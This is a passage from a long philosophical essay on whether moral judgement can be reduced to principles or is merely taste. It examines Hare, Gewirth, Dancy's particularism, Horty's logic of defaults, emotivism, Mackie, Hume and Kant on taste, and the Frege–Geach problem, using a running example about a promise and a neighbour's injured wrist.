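The argument works even if B has no debts, because he can imagine being in A's place. It contains no moral premise, but it needs the fourth step, about what B is willing to accept. Hare stressed that universality alone yields no substantive moral conclusion. It makes people choose between statements that they cannot consistently hold together.

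B could have A locked up without claiming that he ought to, and then Hare's argument would not apply. He could also make the claim and accept its consequences. Hare called a person who does this a fanatic, and imagined a Nazi who wants all Jews killed and, when he discovers that his own parents were Jewish, agrees that he and his family should die. Hare conceded in 1963 that logic could not refute such a man, and took comfort in thinking that such people are very rare.

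Ruth and Adam also pass Hare's test, though they are not fanatics. Ruth can imagine standing at the door with a broken wrist as the car drives off and still think the driver ought to keep the promise. Adam can imagine losing the chance of a job and still think the driver ought to go to the hospital. The test rules out making exceptions for oneself, and neither of them does that.

The test also seems to rule out too much, since a judge who imagined being a convicted thief would not want to go to prison. Hare answered that the judge must imagine being each of the people his decision affects, including the thief's future victims. The judge then has conflicting wishes to reconcile. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that nobody can fully grasp how much another person wants something without coming to want it just as much for herself, should she ever be in that person's position. Someone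 who looks for a verdict she can accept from every position therefore acquires wishes that match everyone's. She can settle conflicts among them as she settles conflicts among her other wishes, by following the stronger. The result is a form of utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, weighted by strength.

Hare did not expect people to calculate like this every day. He distinguished an intuitive level of moral thinking, at which people follow simple principles such as keeping promises, from a critical level, at which they choose those principles and resolve conflicts between them. At the critical level, Ruth's conviction about promises is only a useful habit. If nobody else is affected, Adam is right when the neighbour's wish for an immediate lift is stronger than the friend's wish to get to the interview, say 7 to 6. Ruth is right when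 the strengths are reversed, so nobody has to judge how much a promise matters.

This would be a real reduction of judgement to logic and fact, but three of its premises are open to doubt. The first is that we can measure the wishes of different people on one scale. The second is that understanding a wish means sharing it. A woman who has given up heroin may know exactly how badly she would want it if she relapsed, and still want nobody to give it to her then. Hare set preferences like hers aside by requiring people to be prudent, which for him meant letting the wishes they will have at a given time decide what happens to them then. This may be good advice, but a person who rejects it has not misunderstood the word "ought". The third premise is that only preferences count. Ross thought that a promise counts whatever anyone prefers, and he was not misusing the word either. According to the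 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, posterity is "unlikely to ratify the logical validity of his theory".

Universality is the most secure part of the theory. It stops B from claiming a privilege that he would deny to C. But it can't rank promises against pain, and Hare's way of ranking them depends on a claim about what matters that Ruth can reject without contradicting herself.

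### Gewirth's argument from action

Hare's argument doesn't apply to someone who makes no moral claims. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth tried to give an argument that applies to everyone who acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* describes his argument as an attempt to derive universal human rights from claims that every rational agent must make. Teaching notes from Pomona College (2021) break it into fourteen steps, which one can condense into seven.

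1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent, someone with purposes to pursue.
6. So every agent has this right.
7. So I ought to respect the freedom and well-being of other people as well as my own.

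Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. He used "generic" for the things an agent needs whatever she is trying to do.

The fifth step has a neat defence. Suppose I claim to have the right only because I am an American, or a man. Then I must admit that I would not have it otherwise. But I would still have purposes, and the first four steps would still commit me to claiming the right. So I cannot rest my claim on anything narrower than being an agent.

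The defence of the fourth step is weaker. Suppose I deny that others ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone. Then other people may take them away, so it is permissible that I not have them. But the third step says that I must have them, and Gewirth takes this to be a contradiction. Whether it is one depends on what "must" means. A chess player who needs her queen to win can say that she must keep it, and also accept that her opponent may take it. Her "must" is about what she needs for her purpose, not what the rules allow other people to do. An agent can likewise think that he must have freedom if he is to achieve anything, without thinking that anyone else is obliged to leave him free.

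Gewirth says that at this stage the right is only prudential. According to Pomona College's notes, a prudential right is a claim about what a person needs others to do if she is to achieve her aims, and it imposes no moral duty on them. On this reading, the fourth step does follow from the third. But the sixth step then means only that every agent needs other people not to interfere, and the seventh does not follow from that. A baker may need her rival not to open a shop next door, and the rival may need the same of her. Each can see that the other's need is as real as her own without concluding that she ought to close. If a right does impose duties on others, the fourth step does not follow from the third, so the argument has a gap on either reading.

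Gewirth's defenders point out that he was not trying to deduce a right from a fact. In a passage that Stuart Toddington quotes, Gewirth describes each stage as something the agent "implicitly" judges or must claim. Russell's theorem is about what follows from descriptive premises, so it does not refute him. Deryck Beyleveld's 1991 book defends the argument along these lines and replies to dozens of objections. But the difficulty about the queen arises from the player's own point of view, since she makes both statements herself without contradiction.

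If Gewirth is right, Ruth has to respect the well-being of both her friend and her neighbour, and she can't help both. Gewirth's answer to such conflicts was to rank goods by how necessary they are for action. Basic goods, such as life and physical integrity, come first. Next come the goods that people lose when others lie to them or break promises, and then the means of increasing their abilities. This ranking seems to favour the neighbour. But the wrist will heal equally well after a three-hour wait, so Ruth can ask whether temporary pain is a loss of a basic good or only a hardship that the neighbour can get through. Gewirth's principle would require everyone to count other people's interests, but someone would still have to decide how to classify the pain.

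### A pattern that nobody has stated

Hare and Gewirth each name a principle, but a critic of judgement can also argue that there must be one without knowing what it is. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the main opponent of this idea, defends *particularism*, the view that moral thought does not depend on principles. McDowell had argued that nobody could write down a whole moral outlook as a code. Dancy goes further, doubting even modest principles like Ross's, that having promised to do something always counts in favour of doing it.

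Dancy's chief premise is holism about reasons. A feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. His first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* is that if a thing looks red to me, I normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But if I know that a drug has swapped red and blue in my vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. That an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it may count in favour of the act for someone protesting against a law that interferes in private life. Dancy thinks it would be strange if moral reasons alone were fixed.

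Jackson, Pettit and Smith replied to particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000. They begin with how descriptive information changes our verdicts. If we hear that someone broke a promise, we think she acted wrongly. If we then learn that she did it to save a life, we change our minds, and if we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict. People who have learned the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples can keep responding to new information in this way. If the acts we call wrong had nothing in common that we could describe without moral words, people could not learn the word from examples, just as they could not learn to continue a list of random numbers. Since people do learn the word, there must be a pattern that connects descriptive features with wrongness, and a statement of that pattern would be a moral principle.

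Dancy answers that a person can learn to use a word without learning anything that all its uses share. His example is the word "and". It often joins two statements, but it does something else in "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", and something else again when a parent finds a child out of bed at midnight and asks, "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers are not puzzled by these uses and do not compare them with a central one. Dancy thinks that an experienced judge similarly knows a range of differences that an act's cruelty can make.

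McDowell, replying in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), grants that there is a pattern but denies that everyone can see it. Kind acts might include visiting one bereaved friend, leaving another alone and telling a third a blunt truth. An outsider who did not care about what kindness is for might find nothing in common among these acts, and could not predict which act people would call kind next. Someone who shares the concern can easily apply the concept to new cases. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivists who split a concept like this into a description and an attitude, and suppose that anyone could master the description alone.

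Philosophers call McDowell's claim the shapelessness thesis, because it implies that kind acts have no shape at the descriptive level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes two versions of it. On the weaker version, the meaning of "kind" does not contain a descriptive pattern. This is plausible, but someone who already knew which acts were kind might still discover one among them. On the stronger version, there is no such pattern to discover, and it seems that we cannot establish that by reflecting on concepts alone.

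Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a second argument, from the platitude that whether a word applies to a thing depends on what the thing is like. Tsu's (2012) *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* offers a limited defence of particularism against this argument. The platitude requires some difference between a wrong act and one that is not wrong, but it does not obviously require all wrong acts to share a feature, since each could differ from the permissible acts in its own way. The argument from learning is therefore more important, because it explains why a jumble of differences would not be enough.

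Suppose the argument from learning succeeds and Ruth knows the pattern implicitly, much as she knows the grammar of English. She can often see that a sentence is ungrammatical without working through the rules that explain why. Judging would still be an ability, since people can be better or worse at following a rule they cannot state, but it would consist only of following the rule.

Adam learned the word "ought" too, from much the same examples. He would break your promise once the neighbour's pain lasted two hours, and Ruth only once it lasted five. They agree on cases under two hours and over five, and those cases fit both patterns equally well. The argument from learning shows at most that each of them follows some pattern, not whose pattern is correct. A brain scan that revealed Ruth's full rule would let us predict her verdicts, including any mistaken ones, but it would not give Adam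 a reason to agree with them.

### The missed lunch

A case small enough to write out completely makes it easier to see how holism bears on rules. Suppose Ruth and Adam have arranged to meet for lunch. If both turn up, neither owes an apology. If exactly one misses it, that person owes the other an apology. If both forget, they can laugh about it and neither owes an apology. Let x be 1 if Ruth missed the lunch and 0 if she came, and define y the same way for Adam.

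| Who missed the lunch | x | y | Does one owe the other an apology? | −1 + 2x + 2y − 4xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | No | −1 |
| Ruth only | 1 | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Adam only | 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | No | −1 |

Adding up fixed weights cannot produce all four verdicts. If it could, there would be a starting figure c, a weight a for Ruth's absence and a weight b for Adam's, such that an apology is due exactly when c plus the weights for whoever was absent is greater than zero. The verdicts for "neither" and "both" require that c and c + a + b are each not above zero, so their sum, 2c + a + b, is not above zero. But the verdicts for the other two rows require that c + a and c + b are both above zero, so their sum, which is also 2c + a + b, is above zero, a contradiction.

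The formula in the last column of the table works because of its extra term, −4xy, which makes a difference only when both friends are absent. Its result is positive exactly when an apology is due. Ruth's absence makes an apology due if Adam came, and removes the need for one if he did not. This is holism, since the same feature counts in opposite directions, yet a short rule covers every case. According to the encyclopedia's account of the debate, Pekka Väyrynen makes this general point, as do Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, arguing that reasons can vary with context in ways a rule can capture. Dancy answers that if reasons vary, any principle that fitted them would be a "cosmic accident". The rule about lunch does not look like an accident, because we can explain it by the fact that a person is owed an apology when someone has left her waiting.

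Selim Berker (2007) argues against particularists from the other direction. They typically deny that any finite formula takes us from the reasons in a case to the verdict. But to call something a reason is to say that it counts in favour of an act, and Berker argues that "counts in favour" has no clear meaning without some account of how the things that count combine. The lunch example supports him to some extent, since we can say what Ruth's absence contributes only because we know what happens in each of the four rows.

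Long lists of features are a problem for a critic who expects to find a rule. Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways. A formula may need a weight for each feature, each of the 45 pairs, each of the 120 groups of three, and so on up to the group of all ten, which makes up to 1,023 weights besides the starting figure. A formula that long can reproduce any set of verdicts, even one produced by tossing a coin for each case, so its existence doesn't show whether the person who gave the verdicts was following a principle. In the worst case, we could fill in the weights only by asking her about all 1,024 cases first. Short formulas may still predict well, and psychologists have compared them with experts' verdicts, but whether a short one fits has to be tested in each field.

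A better choice of features can make a formula shorter. Let z be 1 if somebody was left waiting alone. Then −1 + 2z gives the right verdict in all four rows without the awkward fourth term. Some critics of holism use this strategy generally, treating the supposed context as part of one larger reason. But the four verdicts do not settle which formula to extend to new cases. Suppose that Ruth missed the lunch, and Adam came, ran into an old friend and never noticed that she wasn't there. Ruth owes an apology under the first formula but not under the second. Choosing between the formulas requires a judgement about what apologies are for.

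### Horty's logic of reasons

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has worked out a logic that combines reasons without giving them numbers. Its basic rules, which he calls defaults, permit exceptions. "If you have promised to meet someone, meet them" is a default, and so is "If someone is drowning, rescue them." One default may have priority over another. To reach a verdict, we find the defaults whose conditions the case meets, set aside any that conflict with a higher-priority default, and draw the conclusions of those that remain.

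Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, illustrate this with a person who has promised to meet Emma for lunch and passes Max drowning in a canal. Both defaults apply, but the rescue has priority, so the person ought to rescue Max. A default can also lose its force without a stronger one opposing it. If Eric says that Tweety is a bird, I have a reason to believe it. If Rachael then tells me that Eric can't tell birds from other things, I lose that reason, although she has given me no reason to think that Tweety is not a bird. The picture of scales can't account for this, because no opposing reason has been added.

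If neither of two conflicting defaults has priority, the logic yields more than one set of conclusions. In a standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. Thomason (2012), in *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book of the same name, explains Horty's two ways of deriving an "ought" from these sets. The first accepts an "ought" if any of the sets supports it, and the second only if all of them do. If neither the promise nor the wrist has priority, then on the first method you ought to drive your friend and you also ought to drive your neighbour. On the second, you ought to drive one of them, but neither in particular. The logic returns Ruth's verdict if we rank the promise above the pain, and Adam's if we rank the pain above the promise.

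Some priorities come from outside moral judgement. Information about penguins takes precedence over information about birds in general, because penguins are a kind of bird, and a colonel's orders take precedence over a major's. Horty's system can also derive priorities from further defaults. Ruth might hold that commitments people choose to make take precedence over needs they happen to encounter, and deduce her ranking from that. But Adam can offer a different default, such as that the relief of pain takes precedence over arrangements. The system would then need a ranking of these two defaults, and at some point someone has to supply a ranking that the system did not derive. Nair and Horty also doubt that every pair of reasons has a ranking. They cite Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and whose reasons seem to come from entirely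 separate sources of value.

Priorities also don't explain how several reasons combine. Max has an invitation to a distant relative's wedding at an awkward time. He would not go just to see his aunt Olive, or just to see his aunt Petunia, but he would go to see both. Each reason for going has a lower priority than the inconvenience, so a system with only these three priorities wrongly implies that he should stay at home. We could add "seeing both aunts" as a reason with a high priority, but then we should explain how it arises from the other two. Reasons do not always reinforce each other as these do. Two symptoms may each suggest a different disease that a certain drug treats, but together suggest a third disease for which the drug is unsuitable. This example has the same form as the missed lunch. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of which reasons combine and how strong the combination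 is.

Thomason asks how anyone acquires defaults in the first place. We have a good model of how people learn probabilities from evidence, but a default is not a probability, even a high one. When a promise turns out not to be worth keeping, we need to know whether we have found an exception to the default or evidence that we should abandon it. Thomason doubts that anyone has a good answer. Ruth and Adam face the same uncertainty about what to learn from a surprising verdict.

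Horty has since applied his logic to how earlier court decisions bind later courts, most recently in a book on precedent, Horty (2025). On his account, a court that decides a case ranks the reason it relied on above the opposing reasons in that case. Later courts may decide as they see fit as long as they do not contradict the existing rankings. The account also fits Leila, who put a stranger's scalded arm before a promise. If Ruth approved because the stranger was in severe pain, she has ranked severe pain above such a promise, and she must now agree with Adam about the wrist. If she approved because the stranger was in severe pain and might be scarred, she has ranked only the two together above the promise, and she remains free to side with your friend. The logic determines what follows from each reason, but people often approve of an act without settling on a reason. If Ruth did so, she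 must now decide which ranking to accept.

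## The objection that judgement is only taste

Ruth has to choose between two rankings, and logic allows either. She might just be picking the one she likes, as people pick coffee over tea without claiming to have discovered anything. If so, her verdict is not knowledge.

### Ayer and Stevenson on moral words

Suppose I tell a man, "You acted wrongly in stealing that money." According to Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), I have stated only that he stole it. The word "wrongly" expresses my disapproval, as a tone of horror or exclamation marks would, but adds no claim. "Stealing money is wrong" therefore states nothing that could be true or false. Someone who rejects it has different feelings from mine but does not contradict me.

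This view, known as emotivism, differs from the view that moral statements describe feelings. A Gifford lecturer presented it as the last step in a progression. Hume took a moral judgement to report what people generally feel, the Finnish philosopher Edvard Westermarck took it to report what one individual feels, and Ayer took it to report nothing. Ayer denied that moral statements report the speaker's feelings because a person can say without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong. If "wrong" meant "I disapprove of it", he would be contradicting himself. Ayer thought that moral words express feelings without stating that the speaker has them, as a bored tone of voice expresses boredom.

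Ayer relied on the principle that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or could be tested by observation. Critics pointed out that the principle itself meets neither condition. But he also had an argument that does not need the principle. People who claim to know moral truths by intuition cannot decide between conflicting intuitions, because each side can be equally certain. If Ruth and Adam both say that they just see the answer, we learn only about them, not about the promise.

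G. E. Moore had objected to theories of this kind because people plainly argue about values. Ayer replied that in such arguments they dispute only facts, such as a person's motives or the effects of what she did. They hope that an opponent who gets the facts right will come to share their attitude, and if he still doesn't, they give up and resort to abuse. People who condemn the same type of action can also argue about whether a particular act belongs to that type, which Ayer called a plain question of fact. He challenged his readers to imagine an argument about value that does not come down to logic or fact.

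The case of Mr A and his blank cheques seems to meet the challenge. The barristers agree about everything he did and still dispute whether it was negligent, so whether an act belongs to a type is not always a plain question of fact. Ayer could answer that the barristers are only working on the judge's feelings. But they do this by comparing cases, and the judge can examine each comparison and reject it, so they are also giving reasons.

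The American philosopher Charles Stevenson made more room for argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains his distinction between disagreement in belief, where two beliefs cannot both be true, and disagreement in attitude, where two people's wishes cannot both be satisfied and at least one of them wants to bring the wishes into line. Two friends disagree in attitude if one wants to dine where there is music and the other wants a quiet restaurant. Most moral disputes involve both kinds. A union and an employer may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and about whether wages should go up. But John and his mother may agree about the dangers of football while he wants to play and she opposes it. Ruth and Adam are in the same position, because they agree about the wrist and the interview, but you can't make both journeys.

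In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson required that scientific method alone not be enough to establish that something is good. He later concluded that reason may be unable to resolve some ethical disputes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Yale apparently denied him tenure for this conclusion, when people were thinking about wartime atrocities.

Stevenson explains why Ruth and Adam have something to settle, but his account doesn't distinguish their dispute from the one about the restaurant. The friend who wants music need not think the other is mistaken to want quiet, whereas Ruth thinks Adam is wrong. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer, in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, describe this as a persistent problem for expressivists, the modern successors of the emotivists. If moral judgements resemble desires more than beliefs, it is puzzling that we see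 so much moral disagreement.

### Mackie's argument from disagreement

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that Ayer was wrong about what moral words mean. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he held that a person who calls an act wrong does claim that it is objectively wrong, whatever anyone feels about it. But he thought that there are no objective values, so all such claims are false. (One of his arguments was that we would need a special faculty to detect them.)

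Mackie's argument from disagreement starts from the fact that moral codes vary between societies, periods and classes. This variety alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But Mackie thought that scientists disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence, whereas people's moral codes reflect how they live. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than the other way round. He thought this explained the variety better than the idea that everyone perceives the same values but most people perceive them badly.

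A common reply is that societies share basic principles and apply them in different circumstances. Hume had already noticed a weakness in this reply in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Writers of every nation praise justice and prudence, but part of the agreement comes from language, because nobody can use a word like "virtue" correctly without praising the thing it names. Homer and Fénelon both recommend virtue but disagree about what it is. Homer's prudent Ulysses seems to enjoy telling lies, even when he gains nothing by them, while in Fénelon's French retelling Ulysses's son would rather face great danger than depart from the truth.

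Mackie has more difficulty explaining people who turn against the code they grew up with. He said that reformers usually extend rules they already accept, because consistency seems to them to require it. But the defenders of slavery could also be consistent, by denying that Africans were human, so we still need to explain why the abolitionists rejected slavery instead. Mackie could point to sympathy or economic change without saying that the abolitionists perceived a value. His opponent can say that sympathy was how they came to see that slavery was wrong. Disagreement does not help us choose between these explanations.

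The argument is also weaker against Ruth's verdict than against a whole moral code. She and Adam live in the same society and agree about most cases. They differ over waits of two to five hours, and two careful people estimating something difficult might differ by that much.

### The key in the wine cask

Hume's essay on literature and the arts begins with the sceptic's case. An opinion can be false because it refers to something beyond itself, but a feeling does not, so a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about a poem and all be right. Hume replied that nobody believes this when one writer is far better than another. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would seem as absurd as someone who said a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

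Hume retold a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen are asked to judge a cask of wine. Both find it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Hume concluded that the kinsmen's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, but that this would have been harder to prove to the people who laughed at them. In the arts, he thought, general rules can provide the kind of proof that the key did. If an opponent dismisses a critic's judgement, we can find a principle he accepts, confirm it with works he already admires, and show that it applies to the poem in front of him. If he still feels nothing, he has to conclude that he lacks the sensitivity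 to notice what is there.

Hume named five marks of a good critic: sound sense, delicacy of feeling, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He called the joint verdict of such critics "the true standard of taste and beauty". Who they are is a question of fact, which we can argue about like any other. Hume's story of Sancho's kinsmen tasting wine suggests why he wanted a joint verdict, since each man noticed a taste the other missed.

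The key proves that the wine contained iron and leather, but not that iron and leather make wine worse. For that, Hume relied on the idea that people are built alike, so that certain qualities please anyone whose faculties are in good order. In the same way, if Adam notices that the neighbour is close to fainting and Ruth misses it, a nurse can check. If the nurse confirms it, Adam has shown that he observes people better than Ruth does. But if both have noticed everything, no similar check can show how much the pain matters.

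Hume's other evidence works no better for morals. He trusted Homer's reputation because it had survived two thousand years of changing fashions. But approval of slavery also lasted for thousands of years, in many countries, and we do not think this shows the approval was sound. Hume himself treated moral differences differently from literary ones. He thought a sensible reader forgives an ancient poet whose princesses fetch water, but he could not enjoy poems that present cruel heroes as admirable, and saw no reason to try.

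### Kant on the pleasant and the beautiful

In the 1790 work that J. H. Bernard translated as *Kant's Critique of Judgement*, Kant distinguished liking something from judging it. A man who says that Canary wine is pleasant will not mind being corrected to "pleasant to me". But Kant thought that he would make himself ridiculous if he called a building or a poem "beautiful for me", because someone who calls a thing beautiful speaks for everyone. He expects other people to agree and thinks that they lack taste if they don't.

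Someone who calls a poem beautiful cannot prove that he is right. If the poem leaves me cold, a hundred people praising it will not make me find it beautiful, although they may make me wonder whether I have read enough poetry. The poet can cite famous critics and show that he has followed all their rules, but I will sooner believe that the rules are false than let them decide whether the poem is beautiful. Kant compares this to a cook telling me that every ingredient in a dish is delicious, when I still have to taste the dish to judge it.

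These two features of judgements of beauty seem to conflict, and Kant stated the conflict as an antinomy, a pair of opposed claims that both look true.

- Thesis: a judgement of taste does not rest on concepts, because if it did, we could settle disputes about it by proof.
- Antithesis: it does rest on concepts, because if it did not, we could not even quarrel about it or expect anyone to agree.

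Kant's solution is that "concept" means different things in the two claims. The judgement rests on an indefinite concept, the idea of something beyond experience that underlies both the object and the people who judge it. We can know nothing about this, so we cannot derive a verdict from it as we could from a definite concept. The solution removes the contradiction, but it does not help people who disagree about a poem, because nobody can apply the concept.

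Kant also needed to show that we are entitled to expect agreement. He argued that a beautiful thing sets our imagination and understanding into a harmonious free play, and that everyone has these faculties because no one could know anything without them. Rind (2002), in *Can Kant's Deduction of Judgments of Taste Be Saved?*, sets out a well-known dilemma for this argument. If the harmony that pleases us is the same one we need for ordinary knowledge, we should find every object we recognise beautiful. If it is a special harmony, everyone's capacity for ordinary knowledge does not show that everyone will feel it. Rind thinks the argument can at best explain how our demand for agreement could be legitimate, and gives a doubter no reason to believe that it is.

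Kant held that judgements about what is good, unlike judgements of beauty, rest on definite concepts, and that the moral law commands everyone. But Ruth's verdict on the promise has the two features he found in judgements of beauty, since she thinks Adam ought to agree and she cannot prove her verdict. Kant at least shows that a person can make such a claim without confusing it with a report of what she likes.

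### Sibley and Arendt

The British philosopher Frank Sibley explained in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) why the rules fail. Words such as "graceful", "delicate" and "garish" depend on features that anyone can see, such as colours and lines. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and slender curves, but another vase with such colours and curves may be insipid. No list of visible features, however long, guarantees that a thing is delicate. Sibley contrasted this with intelligence. If someone learns quickly, marshals evidence well and solves hard problems, at some point we can no longer deny that she is intelligent. Visible features can still rule out an aesthetic word, so a painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish.

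Even so, critics often get other people to see what they mean by pointing to a detail, comparing the painting with another, or asking how it would look without the dark figure in the corner. McDowell made a similar claim about kindness, and Adam uses the same methods when he tries to make Ruth see the wrist as an emergency. Peter Kivy and other philosophers doubted that Sibley was right about every aesthetic word. The comparison also fails in one respect, because paleness can help to make one vase delicate and another insipid, while Ruth and Adam agree that the pain counts in favour of helping the neighbour.

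Hannah Arendt, the German-American political thinker, took a different idea from Kant. The second of his three maxims for ordinary thinking was to think from the standpoint of everyone else. A person does this by setting aside the private conditions of her own judgement and comparing it with the possible judgements of other people. Kant introduced the maxim to help explain taste, but Arendt, in essays and lectures of the 1960s and 1970, made it the basis of political judgement. She thought that when we form an opinion on a public question, we should imagine how the question looks from as many positions as we can, and that the more we include, the better our opinion will be. We cannot prove the result to others, but we can hope to win their agreement.

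Arendt meant that we should imagine how we ourselves would feel in other people's places, not feel what they feel or count how many are on each side. In one example, she looks at a slum dwelling and imagines how she would feel if she had to live there. Her conclusion may differ from the residents', because years of hopelessness may have dulled them to the conditions. Hare's ideal judge, by contrast, takes on other people's preferences. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that Arendt separated opinion from knowledge so sharply that arguments could no longer connect them. Her method can correct a partial view, but Ruth and Adam have already put themselves in other people's places and still disagree.

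### Three marks that separate morals from liking

Whether Ruth's verdict is a matter of taste partly depends on what she has to do to defend it.

| | "I like coffee better than tea" | "This vase is delicate" | "You ought to drive your friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker owe a reason? | No | She should be able to point to something | Yes, above all to the neighbour |
| Must she treat like cases alike? | No | Only if the vases look the same | Yes, or name a difference that matters |
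| Can she have been mistaken? | Hardly, if that was what she liked | Yes, if she looked carelessly | Yes |

The neighbour can ask Ruth why he should wait in pain, and "I happen to care more about promises" would not answer him. Nobody has to explain wanting coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday, but Ruth has to reconcile her verdict with the one she gave on Leila. If she changes her mind about either, she will say that she was wrong, whereas a man who goes off coffee does not think he was wrong to like it. Judgements about art fall in between. Kant describes a young poet who ignores everyone's low opinion of his poem but comes to share it after more practice, and thinks he has learned something.

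These marks refute the view that moral judgement is a preference like any other. They do not refute Mackie, who agrees that people make moral claims as if there were something to be right about, or an emotivist who can explain the marks. Our conduct affects other people far more than our taste in drinks does, so we might well demand reasons and consistency about conduct even if moral words only express attitudes. But to demand consistency, we must be able to say what makes two attitudes inconsistent.

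### The Frege–Geach problem

The English philosopher Peter Geach raised the problem in the 1960s, drawing on the German logician Gottlob Frege's point that a sentence can have the same content whether or not the speaker asserts it. Geach's example is an obviously valid argument.

1. If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to do it is bad.

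Ayer can say that a person who utters the second line expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat. But "tormenting the cat is bad" does not express disapproval in the first line, which is only about what follows *if* it is bad. Someone can accept that line without disapproving of tormenting the cat at all. If the words mean different things in the two lines, the argument fails in the same way as "Banks lend money, and the river has banks, so the river lends money." An emotivist needs to give the words a meaning that stays the same in both lines.

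Simon Blackburn's first answer, in *Spreading the Word* (1984), was that the "if" line also expresses an attitude. A person who accepts it approves of combining disapproval of tormenting the cat with disapproval of getting someone else to do it. If she disapproves only of the first, her attitudes don't fit together in the way she approves of. Crispin Wright and others objected that such a person has a moral failing, because she falls short of her own ideals, whereas someone who accepts the first two lines of Geach's argument and denies the third seems to have made a mistake in logic.

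Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) gives a more systematic answer. It interprets each line by the complete sets of norms the line is compatible with, rather than by the feeling it expresses.

| Set of norms | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids both acts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Forbids tormenting, allows getting your brother to do it | rejects | accepts | rejects |
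| Allows tormenting, forbids getting your brother to do it | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Allows both acts | accepts | rejects | rejects |

Both premises hold only under the first set, and the conclusion holds under it too, so the argument is valid. Gibbard uses sets of norms the way Russell's proof uses ideal worlds. Nobody has to suppose that one of the sets is true.

The table assumes that no set of norms both forbids and allows the same act. This is obvious, but Nicholas Unwin and Mark Schroeder have argued that expressivists need to explain it. The belief that it is raining conflicts with the belief that it is not because the contents of the two beliefs contradict each other. Forbidding and allowing are two different attitudes to one act, so an expressivist has to say why a person cannot reasonably have both. Gibbard later answered that a person who both rules out an act and permits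 it disagrees with herself, as two people with opposed plans disagree with each other. He took this kind of disagreement as basic, but his critics think he needed to explain it.

Blackburn's project, which he named "quasi-realism", starts from attitudes and tries to justify talking as if there were moral facts. He thinks we can call a moral claim true, since doing so only endorses it. Ruth can also say that she might be mistaken, meaning that she might change her view if she improved, perhaps by learning more about pain or imagining it better. Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this leaves out one sort of error. Suppose Ruth's view would survive every change she would count as an improvement. Then she can't make sense of its being mistaken, although she can still call Adam's view mistaken when it is just as stable as hers. She can reply that she never knows whether her view is that stable, so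 she always has some reason for doubt.

If quasi-realism works, Ruth and Adam can argue, contradict each other and admit mistakes, and some people can be better at judging than others. Blackburn denies only that they do this by detecting facts independent of human attitudes, which is a much weaker claim than that judgement is only taste. The remaining objection is that we assess a judge's improvements by our own moral standards, and Ruth and Adam may apply different ones.

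### Whether both can be right

Some critics take a less severe view, that Ruth and Adam have both judged well. The philosopher Max Kölbel (2004) discussed this as "faultless disagreement", in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. If Ann finds rhubarb delicious and Ben finds it disgusting, many people would say that neither is mistaken.

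It is hard to explain how Ann and Ben can disagree without either being mistaken. If Ann means only that rhubarb is delicious to her, and Ben that it is disgusting to him, neither is mistaken, but they do not disagree, any more than two people do when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not." If they mean that rhubarb is simply delicious or disgusting, not just to them, they disagree, but at least one of them believes something false. Relativists such as Kölbel reply that a statement of this kind is true or false only relative to a person's standards, and that someone is mistaken only if she believes something false by her own standards. On this view, Ann and Ben hold opposite beliefs and neither is mistaken. But if Ann knows that Ben's belief meets the only standard it has to meet, it is unclear what objection she still has to it.

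Hume allowed for blameless differences of a milder kind. He says a man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. No standard can settle which preference is best. But a reader who prefers Ovid can agree that Horace is an excellent poet, so Hume's readers need not hold opposite beliefs.

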